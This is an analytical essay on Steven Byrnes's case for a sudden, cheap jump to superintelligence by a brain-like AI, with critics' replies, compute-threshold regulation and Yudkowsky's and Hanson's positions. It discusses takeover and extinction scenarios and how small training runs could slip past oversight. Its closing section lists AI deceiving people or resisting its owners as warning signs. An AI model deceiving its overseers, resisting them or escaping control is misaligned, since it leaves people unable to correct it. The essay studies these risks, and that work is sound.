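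Byrnes's program would have to learn with far less computation than some estimates give for the brain. One reply in the discussion put the computation in a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, about sixty times Byrnes's figure. Byrnes bases his figure on his own views about what the brain computes, and does not defend it in the post.

His boldest claim is that getting to superintelligence might take between 0 and 30 person-years of research once a brain-like AI first does something impressive. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario based on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

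He argues that language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, while a brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Few people would notice it until it could do things that language models can't. By then, he thinks, its makers would have solved nearly all the hard problems. They could easily improve it further by adding neurons, running it faster, making copies and letting the copies share what they learned. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the answer in some 100,000 neuroscience papers that nobody had known how to use.

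Byrnes expects the jump to take at most two years of calendar time. He doesn't rule out a single training run taking an AI from irrelevant to superhuman within a week. The AI would not know everything at that point, but it could learn any subject in a day or so. He doubts its makers would have sold an earlier version, because their chips would cost so little that they wouldn't need the revenue.

### A foom without self-improvement

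Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers a rough formula for the speed of a takeoff:

rate of improvement = effort put into improving the AI ÷ difficulty of improving it

People who expect language models to take off quickly usually think that improving them is hard and getting harder, but that AIs doing the research will supply enormous effort. Byrnes expects improvement to be easy once the right method is found, so ordinary human effort would be enough.

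Byrnes departs here from Yudkowsky, who relied heavily on AI becoming good at AI research. Byrnes thinks this would come too late to matter much, because an AI that can do excellent AI research would already be able to master most other subjects. Self-improvement would then only shorten the last part of a jump that was nearly over. If he is right, the equations for self-improving research don't settle whether a foom can happen.

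Byrnes's figures support a sudden jump more strongly than they support a small team making it. Five people would need six years to do 30 person-years of work, whereas a hundred researchers could do it in under four months. At the upper end of his range, a big company that noticed the new method in time would overtake its inventors. A basement team would succeed only if the true figure were near the lower end, or if everyone else ignored its work until it was almost finished. Byrnes thinks others might ignore it, because the method would look like one more obscure research topic.

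### Would weaker versions come first?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave the most detailed reply. He estimated about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100s would build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, and would do so before any larger, better-equipped group created powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other developers have not deliberately stopped advancing for a long period, for instance because governments made them.

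He called the figure unstable and said he would probably go slightly higher in a formal forecast, out of respect for people who disagree with him. The figure also covers only part of what Byrnes expects, since the takeoff Byrnes describes could last two years. Greenblatt was more open to sudden jumps in general, giving about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a discovery produces a jump equal to at least two years of ordinary progress.

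Greenblatt also thought that people who believed in the basement scenario should have become less confident. Yudkowsky had not expected AI to have large economic effects before a takeoff, and investors have since put large sums into it. Greenblatt thought this evidence favored a slower takeoff by about two to one. Someone who had given the basement scenario a 50% chance would drop to about 33%, while someone who had given it 95% would still be above 90%.

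Greenblatt mainly argued that developers would find an inefficient version of the new method before an efficient one. Suppose the first version needs a thousand times as much computation as a brain. Only a group with a large cluster could make it do anything useful, and this version might automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the early version with language models, which would make its abilities arrive more gradually.

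He doubted that a simple core implies quick development. He wrote that the main ideas behind a language model would fit into a guide of about thirty pages, yet researchers took many years to get from those ideas to the models of 2025.

Byrnes replied that imitation would probably hold a brain-like AI back. He imagined a device in a clever woman's head that makes her repeat whatever she has heard people say in the same situation. She would no longer ask what they meant, and would learn less. Greenblatt answered that people do learn a great deal from each other, and that developers would find some way to use human data even if the brain doesn't use it in that form. Greenblatt's argument is stronger, because a developer who wants results soon has good reason to try combining imitation with a brain-like AI, though he can't show that the combination would work.

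Another participant argued that natural selection builds a brain in small steps, each of which has to be useful when it appears. If the human brain depends on twenty innovations, a team that has copied some of them should have a partly intelligent machine, and might still need years to copy the rest. An objector compared this to copying a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies its parts one at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Byrnes thought a missing component would usually stop the AI from being impressive at all, so the years of work would come before the threshold he had in mind.

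Using AlphaGo Zero's training curve, Greenblatt made a rough estimate that going from skilled-human to superhuman performance would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If that ratio held for Byrnes's $7,000 training run, the larger run would cost about $200,000 to $2 million, which a small company could raise. So this gap doesn't rule out a small team if Byrnes is right about the starting cost, and Greenblatt's case depends mainly on the first working version being much more expensive.

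### Is the brain already close to the limit?

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, disputed a premise that Yudkowsky shares with many believers in foom. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. If so, a well-designed mind could do far more than a person with the same energy. Cannell argued in essays in 2022 and 2023 that the brain is close to as efficient as an ordinary computer could be.

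The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cannell thought the brain's efficiency shouldn't be judged against this minimum, for three reasons. An operation that uses so little energy is unreliable, and a reliable one needs much more. A signal passing through a synapse does the work of many simple operations. And brains and chips both spend much of their energy moving signals around. Given these factors, he thought it unlikely that a machine could beat the brain by a factor of thousands on the same power.

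His critics replied that his figure for the energy needed to move signals applies to particular kinds of wire and is not a law of nature, and that a machine doesn't have to run on the brain's 20 watts. The 35-megawatt cluster that could carry out a run of 10²⁶ operations draws as much power as 1.75 million brains. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* added that better hardware is only one way to surpass people, and that computers already do so in many fields without being more efficient than a brain.

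If Cannell's argument is right, it rules out a box thousands of times more efficient than a brain, but not one that is as efficient as a brain and uses more power, which is all Byrnes's argument requires. Cannell's argument even gives researchers a reason to copy the brain.

Memory is a more direct problem for Byrnes. The brain has something like 100 trillion synapses. At one byte each, their settings would fill 100 terabytes, and ten H100s hold less than one terabyte. Byrnes has to assume that a program could do the brain's work while storing far less than one number per synapse. This may be true, since nobody knows how much of the detail matters, but the existence of brains doesn't prove it. The reader who brought up Cannell cited an estimate that matching the brain's internal traffic would take 5,000 modern chips, but the estimate came from a chatbot and the reader had not checked it.

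### Byrnes's premises in 2026

In 2025 Byrnes wrote that imitation naturally limits language models to existing human knowledge, and that it was unclear how developers could get much beyond that limit. Developers soon did so in mathematics. Fortune (2026) reports that an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, and the larger proofs followed that autumn.

Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, to answer people who say that if a much better learning method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Mathematicians had been offered a million dollars and lasting fame for a proof, and nobody had found one, but a short, elegant proof might still exist.

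The hypothesis was still open in August 2026. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explained that Claude had made progress only on a related problem about primes. AI helped prove the hypothesis itself that November. This fits Byrnes's comparison, since an idea can go undiscovered for a very long time before it is found. But it also makes a small team in a basement less likely to succeed first. If AI can find proofs that people missed for generations, it might also find the missing learning method, and the companies that run the most AI would have the best chance of getting it first.

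In 2025, Byrnes considered the possibility that language models would find the new method. He expected them to remain research tools, like search engines, and said he wasn't sure he cared if they did find it, because he was concerned with what would happen afterwards. But whether language models find the method matters a great deal for who would have it first.

By the summer of 2026 he had seen the first of the new mathematical results, and he still thought that language models owed most of their ability to imitation. He compared the contribution of imitation to Mount Everest and that of reinforcement learning to an elephant. In his invented example, training on text raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Measured in bits, or doublings of the chance of success, the first stage contributes about 322 and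 the second about 10.

One commenter objected that some bits matter more than others. Most of a model's bits may encode facts such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while the last ten improve how it reasons. Byrnes accepted that reinforcement learning makes a large practical difference. But he pointed out that mathematicians can follow the new proofs using concepts they already have or can look up in textbooks, whereas AlphaZero had built its own understanding of the game from nothing. He still believed that language models would never manage a certain kind of figuring out, especially over long periods, though he found it hard to make concrete predictions from this belief.

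That difficulty weakens his position. He has a fair point that the proofs start from human concepts, but an AI could be enormously powerful without inventing its mathematics from scratch. He also wrote this before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. His other test, whether an AI can found and build a company without human help, is better, and we can't infer from success in mathematics whether language models will pass it.

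### Repeating a result cheaply and reaching it first

The computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls quickly, which can make a small team seem closer to succeeding than it is. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that this amount has halved about every eight months. After nine or ten years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would shrink to what ten H100s can do in two weeks. At the sixfold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, this would take five or six years.

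A small team could then match the abilities of a 2026 model. But the large companies would have had the same five to ten years to improve their methods, and they would have far more chips. More people can use or misuse a known ability when it becomes easier to reproduce, but that doesn't put a small team ahead unless it also has a method the others lack.

Some of the savings also depend on earlier, larger models. Byrnes looks at nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small language model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes splits the difference as follows:

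| Source of the saving | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 times |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 times |
| Code better fitted to the chips | 2.5 times |
| Better training text | 8 times |
| All four multiplied together | 600 times |

The largest item is better text, and Llama 3, a much larger language model, helped select the text in nanochat's training set. Byrnes similarly attributes most of the fall in the cost of running models to distillation from larger ones. A team trying to go beyond the best existing model has no stronger model to learn from.

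Byrnes thinks the learning algorithm itself improved less than tenfold between 2018 and early 2026, apart from the transformer and a correction to how developers balanced network size against the amount of training text. He infers from this that a new method should also mature quickly, if researchers usually get close to a method's limit soon after finding it. He repeated this argument in a note added to his original post in July 2026.

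The evidence is mixed. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the switch to that design can't explain the 700-fold gain that Cunningham and colleagues estimated since then. Better data and the one correction could explain part of it, but the gain looks more like a long series of improvements than Byrnes allows. He answers that a brain-like AI would depend much less on data and large computers, so its developers could experiment faster. But he is assuming that such an AI would need little computing power, which is what he is trying to establish.

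### What would a cheap route mean for regulation?

Most proposals for controlling advanced AI rely on the amount of computing power used. Byrnes's two-week run would use about a twenty-thousandth of the 10²⁶ operations at which California's SB 53 begins to apply. Even the strict international agreement drafted by MIRI's governance team would put only clusters of more than 16 H100s under inspection, so it would not cover a set of ten.

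Byrnes estimates that, once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence. He thinks inspecting giant data centres would then help only slightly. Governments would have to control research itself, which mostly consists of people trying out small models and publishing the results and code. He doubts they could. As an example, he mentions that the United States tried to restrict the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and courts struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional.

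He also worries that campaigners against language models may end up supporting the research he considers most dangerous, the search for a replacement. Researchers doing that work can present it as safer or easier to control, and campaigners might accept this. He believes that most of these researchers sincerely think it is true.

Inspectors could do more in Greenblatt's scenario. If the first working version needs a large cluster, they could find it while few groups can run it, and might gain a year or more before it could run on much less computing power. They would need to know what a cluster was training as well as how many operations it used, since an early brain-like AI might stay below any threshold designed for language models. The rules would have to be in force already, and whoever had the method would have to keep it secret. Byrnes accepts that one group might be far ahead, keep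 its algorithm secret and use its lead for testing, but he thinks this would slow the takeoff by months at best.

### Where Hanson and Yudkowsky stand

Yudkowsky's argument no longer depends on a small team being able to build the AI with little computing power. In MIRI's current statement, he, Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI with human-level generality would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, whoever builds it. They would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and expect human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. In the extinction scenario in his September 2025 book with Nate Soares, the AI comes from a large company and does its decisive thinking on 200,000 chips.

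But he has not dismissed small clusters. The book suggests making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring, a limit that Byrnes's ten chips would exceed. It would also ban publishing research into more efficient methods. These rules go much further than inspecting giant data centres, and they make sense only if a small amount of computing power might be enough.

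Yudkowsky's plan has changed more than his fears. In 2001 he wanted a small team to build a safe AI first. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate in which he told the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving that making superintelligence safe was probably "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled strong disagreement.

Hanson's view has moved less. In 2023 he put the chance of foom at much less than 1%, and he still expected advanced AI to come from many competing organisations whose products people could test and correct along the way. He saw future AIs as descendants of humanity who would probably differ from us, as our more distant human descendants would, and he thought people were too quick to fear them for it.

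He took the small chance seriously enough to propose a remedy that year. AI developers would be liable for any harm their systems caused and would have to carry insurance. Damages would multiply for each of eight warning signs that contributed to an accident, such as an AI improving itself, deceiving people or resisting its owners. This would give developers a reason to avoid the conditions for a foom long before one happened. The scheme can work only if smaller accidents come first, which Greenblatt's weaker versions might cause but Byrnes's sudden jump would not.
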